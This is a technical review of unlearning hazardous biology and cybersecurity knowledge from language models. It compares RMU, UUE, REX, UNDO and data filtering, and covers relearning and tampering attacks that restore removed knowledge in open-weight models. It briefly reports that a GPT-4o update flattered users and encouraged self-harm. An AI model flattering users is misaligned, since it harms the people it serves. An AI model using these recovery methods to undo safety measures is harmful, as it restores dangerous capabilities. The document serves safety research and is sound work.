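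RMU's small average loss on MMLU is misleading, because most of the damage fell on the subjects closest to the target. Yi-34B's virology score dropped from 57.2% to 22.3%, which is no better than guessing and low enough that a medical student would notice. Its computer security score dropped from 84% to 46%, while college biology fell only from 88.9% to 84.0%. If all 57 subjects counted equally, virology and computer security alone would account for about 1.3 points of the two-point fall in the average.

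Li and colleagues didn't try to unlearn chemistry at all, because they weren't sure that the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability.

### Scores from 2026

Many researchers still test on Zephyr-7B, as in *UnlearningSoup* (September 2026). *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) gives a practical reason, which is that researchers can reuse the older methods' published Zephyr scores in their comparison tables.

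In *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026), Wang, Liu and colleagues reported scores for models of up to 34 billion parameters. Their own method, UUE, adds small modules to some layers and lets these modules change activations only in directions that the retain set hardly uses.

| Model | Method | Biology | Cybersecurity | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | None | 64.5% | 44.5% | 60.8% |
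| Zephyr-7B | Gradient ascent | 24.7% | 24.3% | 24.3% |
| Zephyr-7B | NPO | 48.2% | 34.1% | 44.0% |
| Zephyr-7B | RMU | 40.9% | 30.4% | 42.4% |
| Zephyr-7B | UUE | 37.0% | 33.8% | 48.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 47.2% | 70.8% | 63.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | RMU | 46.9% | 28.3% | 57.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | UUE | 31.6% | 22.9% | 59.0% |
| Yi-34B | None | 75.3% | 49.7% | 72.6% |
| Yi-34B | RMU | 51.2% | 29.0% | 70.6% |
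| Yi-34B | UUE | 45.2% | 27.4% | 71.0% |

Gradient ascent lowers accuracy on both hazardous subjects to the supposed ideal of 25%, the score expected from random guessing, but the model also falls to chance on everything else. On Zephyr, UUE preserves more general knowledge than the other methods, though it still loses 12 points.

The comparison with RMU is less reliable. RMU lowered Zephyr's general knowledge score by 18 points here but by only one point in the original paper. Perhaps the settings were worse, or the MMLU average leans towards subjects near the target, as Wang and colleagues seem to say. On Yi-34B, RMU left the biology score at 51.2%, against 30.7% in the original. The other five figures in those two rows match the original exactly, so 51.2% may be a copying error. The starting biology and cybersecurity scores for Llama-3-8B also look swapped, since every other model does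 better on biology. If the correct figure for RMU on Yi-34B is 30.7%, RMU beat UUE on biology by 14.5 points instead of losing to it by 6.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (October 2026) tests a method called REX on the newer models Qwen3.5, Intern-S2 and Gemma 4. These are mixture-of-experts models, which contain many components ("experts") and use only a few of them for each fragment of text. REX moves hazardous knowledge into particular experts, removes those experts, and finishes with a light round of RMU. On biology questions, Qwen3.5 scored 11.6 points lower after REX than after RMU alone, and Intern-S2 scored 7.8 points lower, but Gemma 4 scored lower after RMU alone. On cybersecurity questions, Qwen3.5 scored nearly the same after either method.

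REX also preserved most of the model's general ability, but scores again fell on subjects closely related to the target. Gemma 4 scored 59.8% on those subjects after REX and 60.4% after RMU. Because these scores are so close, the drop probably comes from overlap between the subjects rather than a flaw in either method. However, REX takes its last step from RMU, so the two results are not fully independent.

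### What a low score shows

A model that had lost only dangerous knowledge should score above 25%, because some of the questions aren't dangerous. Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, went through a sample of 128 cybersecurity questions and judged 20 of them harmless. One asks which command changes the permissions of a file. Their model, Gemma 2 9B, answered 58% of the cybersecurity questions correctly before unlearning. If it keeps that accuracy on the 20 harmless questions and guesses on the other 108, it should score

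$$\frac{108 \times 0.25 + 20 \times 0.58}{128} \approx 30\%$$

This is probably too low, since the harmless questions tend to be the easy ones. If the model gets all 20 right, the figure rises to 37%.

The sample is small, and other experts might draw the line elsewhere. Finding 20 harmless questions out of 128 is statistically compatible with about 10% to 23% of the whole set being harmless. The audit still changes how to read the published results. With Zephyr's starting score of 44%, the same formula gives 28.0%, so scores below that are not a further improvement. RMU's original result was 28.2%, which looks like perfect forgetting, unless Zephyr used to answer the easy questions well, in which case RMU also removed ordinary computing knowledge.

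A multiple-choice test also can't distinguish a model that would write a fluent wrong answer from one that would refuse or write nonsense, because the usual procedure checks only which of the letters A to D the model gives the highest probability. Easley and Farquhar found that after RMU, Gemma's answers often included strings of repeated words such as "of". A model that had never been trained on the subject would make mistakes in normal sentences.

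A model that lacks the tested knowledge can also score above 25%. When Easley and Farquhar turned TOFU into a multiple-choice test, Gemma got more than 60% right without training on any of the invented authors, because the wording gave many answers away. For example, one question asked how Carmen Montenegro uses her Chilean background in her novels, and the text of several wrong options said they were incorrect. WMDP's writers were more careful, but any question that can be answered by elimination still raises such a model's score.

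A more basic problem is that a developer can reach a low score without removing any knowledge. Gated activation redirection changes the model's activations while it runs and leaves every parameter unchanged. It lowered Zephyr's cybersecurity score from 43.1% to 26.5% and its MMLU score by less than one point. This is suppression under any definition, yet *Gated Activation Redirection* reports a better score for it than the original paper reported for RMU.

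RMU changes parameters in only three layers. Li and colleagues argued that it does more than hide the knowledge, because simple classifiers trained on each layer's activations recovered the right answers only slightly more often than chance. The earlier method failed a similar test, because classifiers could still recover answers about Harry Potter from the model that had supposedly forgotten the books. But these classifiers rely on activations, which RMU scrambles. The later layers, which RMU doesn't change, may still hold the knowledge in their parameters but never receive usable input.

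Li and colleagues concede that RMU may obscure knowledge more than remove it, and further training on the forget set restored their model's cybersecurity score. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis that attributes much of RMU's effect to the noise it injects when it detects a hazardous context, a description that fits the two losses well.

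### From the benchmark to the laboratory

Even a perfect measure of what a model knows would not show how much that knowledge helps anyone. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, studied this with a randomised laboratory trial in summer 2025. For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. Everyone could use the internet. The 77 people in one group could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. The researchers chose these models for their performance on biology benchmarks.

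Four of the 77 people with access to the models (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within chance. More of the people with the models succeeded at growing cells (68.8%, against 55.3%), and they did so about six days sooner. A larger share of them also completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that a model makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful source.

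With nine completions in total, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It also provides little evidence about experts or models released since. For unlearning, the important result is that the models performed strongly on written tests but gave only modest help in the laboratory. They gave participants good step-by-step instructions for routine work, but often got details wrong when a task required specific materials. Participants also had to handle the equipment themselves, a skill that multiple-choice questions can't test.

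A developer who halves a model's biology score can't claim to have halved the risk. The WMDP paper similarly warns that a model with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to put its knowledge together in the right order. Scores probably track risk more closely in cybersecurity, where a model can do much of the work itself on a computer.

### Dangerous abilities from harmless knowledge

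Barez and colleagues consider privacy the most promising use of unlearning and are much more doubtful about using it to remove hazardous knowledge. A developer can identify the records that contain someone's address, but an ability such as finding a weakness in a program draws on knowledge from many fields, most of it harmless. A model that has unlearned everything in a forget set about attacking computer systems may still be able to work out an attack from its knowledge of ordinary programming.

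WMDP's design reflects the idea that a weapon requires several components, so a model that has lost knowledge of one might be unable to help with the whole. This works only if the model can't reconstruct the missing piece from what it still knows, which a benchmark that tests one fact at a time can't measure. Some biological facts are very hard to infer because only an experiment could have established them. Much of computer security is easier to work out, because a model that reads and writes code well can analyse a program it has never seen. Unlearning should therefore work better in biology than in cybersecurity, and less well in both as models get better at reasoning.

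Barez and colleagues rely here more on examples than on measurements, so their paper doesn't show how often a model would fill such a gap. They also suggest that a model that has unlearned one way of making a dangerous substance might provide another that is harder to detect. This is possible, but they report no experiment in which it happened.

The harm to legitimate users is easier to show. Network defenders need to know how attackers work, and vaccine developers need to know virology. The scores above show that RMU removes introductory knowledge of cybersecurity and virology along with the hazardous part.

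Unlearning can also make the model itself less safe. Barez and colleagues note that a model without a detailed understanding of security flaws might miss similar flaws in new situations. For example, a programming assistant might write an insecure login page and then approve it when the user asks for a review. A chatbot is also less likely to refuse a dangerous request if it doesn't know why the request is dangerous, just as a filter can't block pictures of Spider-Man without information about what he looks like. RMU has the same problem. Its edited layers have to distinguish hazardous text from harmless text to scramble the hazardous text, but the rest of the model receives only the scrambled version and can't explain what is wrong.

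### A narrow target and vetted users

Li and colleagues anticipated much of this drawback. They wrote questions mainly about offensive knowledge, so that researchers trying to score well on the benchmark have no reason to remove knowledge of safety procedures or defensive techniques. They also proposed that developers run two versions of a model. Ordinary users would get the unlearned version, while security professionals, virologists and other approved users would get the original under strict conditions. Developers would have to verify who the approved users are and what they intend to do.

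Targeting a narrow set of knowledge helps only if the method can remove that knowledge alone, and so far models have lost some knowledge of neighbouring subjects each time. Li and colleagues attribute this to their retain set, since the model can't learn from Wikipedia articles exactly where hazardous biology ends. They had prepared a retain set of harmless biology papers that should have marked the boundary better. But RMU was less effective at removing hazardous knowledge when the retain set resembled the forget set, apparently because training on the harmless papers taught the model some of what it was meant to lose. The developer may have to choose between leaving some of the hazardous knowledge in place and losing some of the ordinary knowledge around it.

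Vetted access is a better answer for professionals, provided the model runs on the developer's own servers. It could also be cheap, because removing UUE's added modules restores the original model. A company could use one set of parameters for everyone and switch the modules off for approved users. However, this also shows that the hazardous knowledge is still in the parameters. That is acceptable on a company's own servers but not in an open-weight model, where anyone could remove the modules. REX cuts experts out of the model, and a developer could publish the model without them.

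Vetting does little for people who would never apply for approval, such as a student revising for a virology exam. It also doesn't help a programmer whose assistant no longer detects security flaws, because most people use the model that has undergone unlearning. A company can reduce the risk of missed flaws by having a second model, with its knowledge intact, check requests and answers.

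## Whether removed hazardous knowledge returns

Someone who wants to build a weapon has a reason to try to recover hazardous knowledge removed from a model, whereas usually nobody tries to recover an old address that a company deleted at a person's request. If the model is open-weight, an attacker can train it further on their own computer for as long as they like, so a method that hides hazardous knowledge well enough for an ordinary chatbot may be of little use in a published model.

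Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that once a developer publishes a model's parameters, users can change the model and share copies, and the developer can't see what they do with it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update of GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not withdraw gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because it is an open-weight model, with more than 3 million downloads a month.

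Enough further training can undo any safeguard, and someone with enough money could train a new model from scratch. Casper and colleagues conclude that developers can only hope to make harmful training onerous. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, a study from the open-weight developer Reflection, write the goal roughly as

$$\max_{a,\,f} M_f(a(\theta)) \le \tau$$

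where $\theta$ is the edited model, $a$ is any attack within a given budget, $M_f$ is the score on the removed ability under test format $f$, and $\tau$ is the highest score the developer will accept. The edit must also leave other abilities nearly unchanged. The maximum makes this stricter than most unlearning tests, which report averages, because an attacker needs only one successful attempt.

### Hidden or relearned?

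Suppose an unlearned model scores 27% on a test of hazardous biology, then 60% after further training on biology papers. The knowledge may have remained in the model's parameters, or the model may have learned it from the papers. The relearning test on the Harry Potter model couldn't distinguish between these explanations.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found a way to do so. They start from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Imagine a world in which it dated from 1949 and the model had learned that instead. If unlearning has removed the date, nobody should be able to tell from the parameters which of the two years the model once knew. With $Y$ for the true answer, $\theta$ for the trained parameters and $U$ for the unlearning method, the condition is

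$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. Nobody can compute this for a real language model, so Deeb and Roger test it indirectly:

1. They collect facts that the model knows and that reveal nothing about each other. Knowing that Juan Carlos I became king of Spain in 1975 doesn't help anyone date the release of *Pac-Man*.
2. They divide the facts at random into five groups of 157.
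3. They apply the unlearning method to all five groups.
4. They train the unlearned model on four of the groups and test it on the fifth.

The four groups contain no information about the fifth, so training on them can't teach the model the fifth group's facts. If accuracy on the fifth group still rises, those facts must have remained in the parameters, and the training has only reversed a general tendency not to produce them.

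Deeb and Roger ran the test mainly on Llama 3 8B with four kinds of facts: dates of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions grouped into unrelated subjects, WMDP questions, and the birth years of invented people. WMDP needed heavy pruning, because many questions were near-duplicates or tested a skill, and only 785 of 3,260 remained. The unlearning methods were gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, each adjusted so that accuracy on other material fell by no more than 5%. The main result is a recovery rate:

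$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model on the fifth group after training}}{\text{accuracy of the original model on the fifth group after the same training}}$$

For facts from the model's main training run, the rate was at least 88% with every method. Giving the original model the same training cancels out any gain from practice with the question format.

The recovery rate includes lucky guesses, so it somewhat overstates how much knowledge survived. If the original model scored 70% on questions with four options, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 61.6%. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing from both scores leaves 36.6 of 45 points, or about 81%. Even if a method removed all the knowledge, guessing alone would give a recovery rate of about 36% (25/70).

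The results were different for the invented birthdays, which Deeb and Roger had added by fine-tuning. RMU's recovery rate was again high, but the rates for the other two methods were below 35%, which suggests that few birthdays remained hidden in the model. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, making such changes easier to reverse.

As a control, a model that had never learned the birthdays reached at most 31.2% after training on four groups, so the groups were almost independent. In an earlier version of the list, some names accidentally appeared twice with different birth years, and the birthdays then seemed to return after all three methods. The historical dates have no such control because nobody has a copy of Llama that wasn't trained on them.

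Even when Deeb and Roger applied the unlearning method RMU so strongly that accuracy on what the model should keep fell to 25%, further training brought back most of the removed historical dates.

They also checked that the test can detect knowledge that is still in a model. They trained birthdays into the first half of a model's layers, then unlearned them by changing only the second half, which left the stored facts untouched. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and further training on other birthdays raised it to 83%.

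A low score after further training is weaker evidence than a high one. If a method hid each fact in a separate part of the network, training on some facts might not uncover the others. The test also doesn't cover much of the cybersecurity problem, because nobody can divide a skill like writing code into independent facts.

### Recoverable or destructive

Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, found that six common methods tend either to leave the knowledge recoverable or to destroy much else along with it. They measured the share of forgotten answers they could recover without changing the model's parameters, and the share of answers that were irrelevant or nonsensical. On average across the methods, they recovered 51% of the forgotten answers about BBC news, 31% of those about Harry Potter and 54% of those on WMDP biology.

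One version of NPO had a high recovery rate early in training and produced nonsense later. RMU was less prone to nonsense, but its recovery rate was hard to reduce further. Zhang and colleagues attribute the damage to a loss that penalises every word of a passage equally. Eldan and Russinovich objected to gradient ascent for the same reason.

The WMDP figure is weaker evidence than it looks because Zhang and colleagues tried several prompts per question, and three random guesses at a four-option question will include the right answer 58% of the time. The news figure is more convincing because a model is unlikely to guess the exact size of a pay rise.

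Proud and Fram found the same dilemma in November 2026, using harmless stand-ins for dangerous abilities. In one case, they wanted Qwen3-8B to lose its ability to program in Perl but keep Python and Bash. When they applied RMU to a single layer, they could stop at the intended level of forgetting without excessive damage in all five runs, but each time the model regained at least half of its lost performance after training on just eight examples. With wider edits, they could stop at the intended level without excessive damage in at most two of five runs. In one run that edited all 36 layers, the share of Perl problems solved fell from 45.5% to 11.4% within six training steps, which would have left a developer almost no time to stop.

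An unlearning method can also do too much damage elsewhere in the model and still leave the targeted knowledge recoverable. Proud and Fram tried 24 versions of RMU on geography facts, and all of them exceeded the limits on such damage. In the eight versions that edited the deepest layer, the model preferred the correct completion only 47–60% of the time, but a differently worded test still recovered the true answer every time.

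Some of the apparent forgetting may not reach the published model. Developers usually train with high-precision numbers and save the result in a format that keeps fewer digits. Near 0.0123, for example, the values that format can represent are about 0.00006 apart, so a change of less than half that disappears. In early runs with two gentle methods, the saved copies showed between 2.3 and 7.2 times less forgetting than the models in training. The saved copies also ran their calculations at lower precision, so rounding of the parameters may not explain the whole difference. Either way, developers should test the file they plan to publish.

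### Training for durability

Several methods try to make unlearning withstand later training. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) does this by solving

$$\min_\theta \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \rho} \mathcal{L}(\theta + \delta)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the unlearning loss and $\delta$ is a change to the parameters no larger than $\rho$. At each step the program looks for the small change that would bring back the most forgotten material, then adjusts the model so that the material would stay forgotten even after that change. Another method, RepNoise, pushes the model's internal representation of harmful text towards random noise.

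Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, compared these and other methods on Llama 3.1 8B. They counted the steps of ordinary further training before each version scored above 60% on WMDP biology. In one of their five training settings the averages were:

| Version of the model | Score before training | Steps to pass 60% |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 48.2% | 20 |
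| RMU | 25.9% | 30 |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | 30 |
| NPO | 28.2% | 40 |
| NPO with SAM | 27.5% | 43 |
| TAR (tamper-resistant training) | 29.0% | 66 |

Adding SAM to NPO made it last three steps longer, well within the variation between runs. TAR did best here, but the 66 steps it lasted are still very little training. In the mildest setting, TAR's score was only 30.7% when the test ended after 510 steps, and a developer who had tested only that setting would have thought it durable. Rosati and colleagues also prove a limit on a broad class of defences that only slow training down, including one of their own. An attacker who knows enough can restore fast training with effort that grows only linearly.

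The comparison doesn't separate hidden knowledge from new learning. The score of the model without unlearning also rose from 48.2% to above 60%, so the training must have taught it something, if only how to answer such questions. The distinction hardly matters for durability, since an attacker doesn't care whether the model remembered the biology or learned it again.

Removing knowledge from a model does not guarantee that the knowledge will be hard to relearn. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) gives a mathematical example in which a model contains no information about an excluded dataset but recovers the associated ability in a single training step. Two models with the same information can also recover at different speeds. These cases are constructed, and ordinary models may never behave so extremely, but they show that a model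 could fully meet Deeb and Roger's definition and still be easy to retrain.

The newest papers report larger gains than those from SAM. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), Zephyr-7B scored 26% on WMDP biology after unlearning with NPO. Further training on 60 samples raised the score to 63%, about what it had been before unlearning. With an added "immunization" step, the score after training was 36%. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) found that its method generally slowed recovery, but describes the result as "delayed rather than prevented". *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) adds a training stage after RMU that reduced recovery on WMDP and MUSE, whether the later training was harmful or harmless. The added stage also made it easier to teach the model a new, unrelated task. Legitimate users often want to train open-weight models, so a defence that blocked all further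 learning would remove much of the reason for publishing them.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, repeated Deeb and Roger's test with newer methods and offer an explanation of why ordinary unlearning reverses so easily. A model's activations vary along many directions. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation and are shared by most of the forgotten facts, while many minor ones differ from fact to fact. Ordinary unlearning mainly moves activations along the dominant directions, and later training on some of the facts pushes them back for all of them. Under simplifying assumptions, the share of the change that $T$ steps of training reverse is about

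$$1 - e^{-c\sigma^2 T}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance along a direction and $c$ is a constant. By the time training has reversed 90% of the change along a dominant direction, it has reversed only about 2% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance.

Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), subtracts the dominant part of the activations before computing the unlearning loss, so the training has to work on the rest. They combined it with two existing techniques. MLP Breaking makes the outputs of certain layers unlike the original ones, and CIR removes dominant directions from each parameter update. The table gives accuracy on the held-out facts before and after training on the others:

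| Method | Cybersecurity | Biology | MMLU after unlearning each subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 64.0% | 65.1% |
| RMU | 28.7% → 54.6% | 26.7% → 49.8% | 52.8% / 45.5% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% → 55.8% | 29.9% → 58.8% | 61.8% / 58.7% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% → 37.2% | 22.1% → 29.7% | 65.0% / 64.8% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% → 31.6% | 22.8% → 26.4% | 64.7% / 64.5% |

The last row improves greatly on the 2024 results. The biology score stays close to chance, and the model loses almost none of its general knowledge. Most of the improvement comes from CIR, which lowered the final cybersecurity score by 18.6 points. MCU lowered it by another 5.6, but adding MCU to RMU without CIR made a difference of less than one point.

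It is less clear whether the knowledge is gone. MCU is designed to change the directions that differ from one fact to the next, which is close to the case Deeb and Roger warned their test might miss. A low score could mean the model has lost the facts, or that MCU has hidden each one separately. Someone with a collection of hazardous papers could also train the model on the facts they wanted back, which this test excludes by design.

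Protection against one kind of tampering may not carry over to another. Proud and Fram trained three models to keep refusing certain questions even after an attacker edited their parameters in a particular way. After that edit, the models still refused 89% to nearly 100% of the time, while ordinarily trained models never refused. But when both groups were trained further, they had largely stopped refusing by the first check, after eight training steps.

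The method in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) doesn't survive full retraining either, but the developer can reapply the same change to the parameters afterwards. This would suit a company that keeps its model on its own servers and lets customers train it through its own service. It wouldn't help with an open-weight model, because the person who retrained it would have to agree to reapply the change.

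### Distilling into a fresh model

The remedies so far all edit the model that learned the hazardous material. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) propose moving the wanted behaviour into a new model through distillation, in which a "student" model learns to imitate the output probabilities of a "teacher" model. Companies already use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of large models.

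Lee and colleagues first tested whether perfect imitation of the retraining reference would be enough to keep removed knowledge from returning. They trained one small model on English and Korean text and a reference model on the English text alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the reference on both languages until their outputs were almost identical. When both models were later trained on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A third model, which had started from random parameters and imitated the same reference, learned Korean about as slowly as the reference. The results were similar when the abilities to forget were multiplication and division.

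Two models can give the same answers and still differ greatly in how quickly they recover an ability, which is a serious problem for tests like TOFU's forget quality.

A fresh student never receives the teacher's parameters. It starts with random ones and learns only from the teacher's predictions. If unlearning has made those predictions uninformative for Korean text, the student can't learn Korean from them, even though the teacher's parameters still contain that knowledge. The bilingual model already had parameters that worked for Korean, and could match the reference by no longer using them.

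The developer also doesn't have to find and delete every Korean document. Korean text can remain in the distillation data because the student is trained to match the teacher's useless predictions rather than the actual next word. The unlearning step needed labels for less than 0.01% of the original training data.

A poorly unlearned teacher limits how well its student resists relearning. On arithmetic, a teacher unlearned with RMU still solved 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems, a skill it was meant to lose, and only 62% of the addition and subtraction problems, a skill it was meant to keep. A better teacher scored 1.3% and 80%, and its student resisted relearning better.

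Training a student from scratch costs about as much as training the original model. Lee and colleagues therefore developed a cheaper version called UNDO, which partly damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation. The damaged parameters are

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\alpha$ sets how much of the original to discard and $\beta$ scales the noise. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a parameter of 0.50 and a noise value of −0.20 would give $0.4 \times 0.50 - 0.06 \times 0.20 = 0.188$. The unlearned model then acts as teacher until the damaged copy has regained at least 95% of its performance on the wanted material, or has gone through the training data once.

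More damage makes the unlearning more durable, but the repair then takes more computation. On the language and arithmetic tasks, the strongest settings made the model as resistant to relearning as one retrained without the unwanted data, using 60–80% of the computation that retraining took. Ordinary unlearning on these tasks, by comparison, took at most 500 steps. Even after perfect unlearning, the model could still learn Korean as quickly as one that never knew any.

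UNDO gave weaker results on hazardous knowledge. When Lee and colleagues applied it to Gemma-2-2B with $\alpha = 0.25$, it slowed the return of both biology and cybersecurity knowledge, but MMLU accuracy was on average 4.9 points lower. The overall trade-off between durability and general knowledge was about the same as for other methods. With $\alpha = 0.6$, which had worked well on the small tasks, MMLU accuracy fell to 25%, the level of random guessing.

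The researchers blame the short repair, which is plausible. Repairing the small models at that setting had taken about 20% and 35% of their original training data. Gemma's repair used 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of its original two trillion, so even a 20% repair would take more than a thousand times as much text. Nobody has shown that the longer repair would work, and hazardous biology is harder to separate from useful biology than Korean is from English. The method best suits a developer that already plans to distil a large model into a smaller one, because unlearning the large model first would add little to the cost.

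## Keeping hazardous material out of training

A developer who never trains a model on hazardous text has nothing to unlearn later, but must decide what counts as hazardous before training begins and then find that text among hundreds of millions of documents. Filtering also gives researchers a pair of models trained from scratch, one with the hazardous material and one with most of it left out. Work on WMDP had lacked such a pair. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues built several such models at the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute. These are the closest thing to a retraining reference for hazardous knowledge.

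### A word list and a classifier

The researchers wanted to remove the kind of biology that WMDP tests, so they started from the 24,453 papers in the benchmark's own forget set. Their filter has two stages:

1. A program searches every training document for 6,178 technical terms, such as "viral assembly". A language model had picked these out of the papers, and the researchers dropped terms that occur mostly in general biology. A document with fewer than two of the terms stays in the training data.
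2. A small language model, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, rates the documents that contain two or more terms. The developer discards those that score above a chosen threshold.

About 92% of web documents pass the word list, so the slower classifier runs only on the rest. The researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little, so they set the classifier's threshold at 0.0105, which discards even a document rated 98% likely to be harmless. At a threshold of 0.5, the two stages together removed 0.94% of the web documents, compared with 8.42% for the word list alone. By the classifier's estimate, about eight in nine of the documents that the word list catches are probably harmless.

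The researchers trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion more with a larger share of scientific papers and instructions. They trained the filtered models twice on a small part of the remaining text so that every model had the same amount of training. One training run took about five days on 128 GPUs, and the computing contract for all the runs cost $476,000. Applying both filter stages to all the data added only 0.83% to the computation.

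| Filter | Documents removed (web text / final stage) | Hazardous biology, options shown | Hazardous biology, options hidden | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Word list only | 8.4% / 9.4% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Word list, plus classifier in the final stage | 8.4% / 5.0% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

For the test with options shown, the researchers dropped 405 WMDP questions that three other models had all answered correctly without seeing the question. Always picking the longest option gets 46% right on the full set. For the test with options hidden, they separately computed the probability the model assigned to each of the four answers and took the most probable as its choice. Random guessing gets 25% right in both tests.

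### How an ignorant model scores

The filtered models do no better than chance when they can't compare the answer options, so they seem to know very little of the targeted biology. They still get about a third of the questions right when they can see the options. On the full set of WMDP biology questions, the model with the word-list filter scored 39.9%.

The usual target for unlearning is 25%, but this last figure suggests that a model that has read very little on the subject scores much higher. RMU brought Zephyr-7B to 31.2%, also on the full set, which is probably lower than Zephyr would have scored if its developers had filtered its training data. RMU may therefore have overshot, as gradient ascent did with the postcodes.

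The filtered models' lower scores don't come from unfamiliarity with multiple-choice tests. Extra training on 98,764 multiple-choice documents raised the scores of a filtered and an unfiltered model by the same two points.

The filtered models are still only an approximate reference, because the filter removed plenty of harmless virology and must have missed some hazardous text. The filter also suits this benchmark unusually well, since its word list came from the collection of papers used to write the benchmark's questions. A developer without such a collection for a topic would probably get a weaker result.

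### Training the knowledge back in

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by training their models on the WMDP papers. Two passes through the papers took 10,000 training steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted better than the alternatives in all but one comparison, and the researchers put the improvement over earlier safeguards at more than tenfold. The unlearned models that Rosati and colleagues tested, in a different set-up, had lasted between 30 and 66 steps.

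The attack stopped at 10,000 steps, which isn't much work for a determined attacker. It took 17 hours on two GPUs, or about 0.2% of the GPU time for one of the original training runs. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run a hundred steps can run thousands. They expect that finding suitable text would be harder, and point to the cost of making WMDP. But the documents in this experiment are published papers, and a literature search would find similar ones. Their argument is more convincing for material that never appeared in a journal.

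The researchers also applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model after training. Like RMU, this method trains a model to produce unusable activations for hazardous text. Before any attack, circuit breaking and filtering did about equally well, with circuit breaking giving lower scores when the answer options were shown and filtering giving lower scores when they were hidden. But ordinary training on Wikipedia articles that contained no hazardous biology quickly undid circuit breaking, while it did not increase the filtered models' hazardous knowledge. A company that adapts an open-weight model to its own documents could therefore undo circuit breaking without meaning to.

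O'Brien and colleagues also tried to misinform the model, rather than only leave it ignorant, by adding false biology papers written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet to the final stage of training. This often raised its scores on hazardous biology, perhaps because even false papers made it familiar enough with the subject to guess better. *DETER* (2026) tests whether training against the excluded documents at intervals during the main run makes the topic harder to learn later.

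### Hazardous sentences in harmless documents

Anthropic ran a similar filtering experiment, with a much smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained new models on the rest. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a 33% reduction because they count from the 25% that guessing would give:

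$$\frac{33.7 - 30.8}{33.7 - 25} = \frac{2.9}{8.7} \approx 33\%$$

The unfiltered model had so little hazardous knowledge that the filter could not prevent much. The experiment is more informative about side effects. Filtering did not significantly lower scores on MMLU, code or prose. Chen and colleagues left resistance to further training for later work.

They also found that a classifier's test score can be a poor predictor of how well it works as a filter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions on what to flag, sorted test documents better than their other classifiers. But when they added it as a second check after a classifier that needed less compute, the resulting model did slightly better on the hazardous questions than one trained without any filter. The test documents were answers written by Claude, which probably look quite different from real web pages.

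Both projects discard whole documents, which works poorly when a hazardous sentence appears in an otherwise harmless page. Models can learn from such fragments, as OpenAI's GPT-2 did when it picked up some basic French from English documents that contained occasional French phrases. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) therefore filters individual fragments of text. A classifier marks the unwanted fragments, and the training program ignores them when it adjusts the parameters. In a second version of the method, the program also replaces them with a placeholder, so the model never receives them.

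Their models were too small to test meaningfully for dangerous abilities, so they removed medicine instead and tried to keep biology. Replacing the fragments left the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicting medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Discarding documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to training an unfiltered model with about one-thirtieth of the computation. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one wrote that bone cysts "are a type of bacteria".

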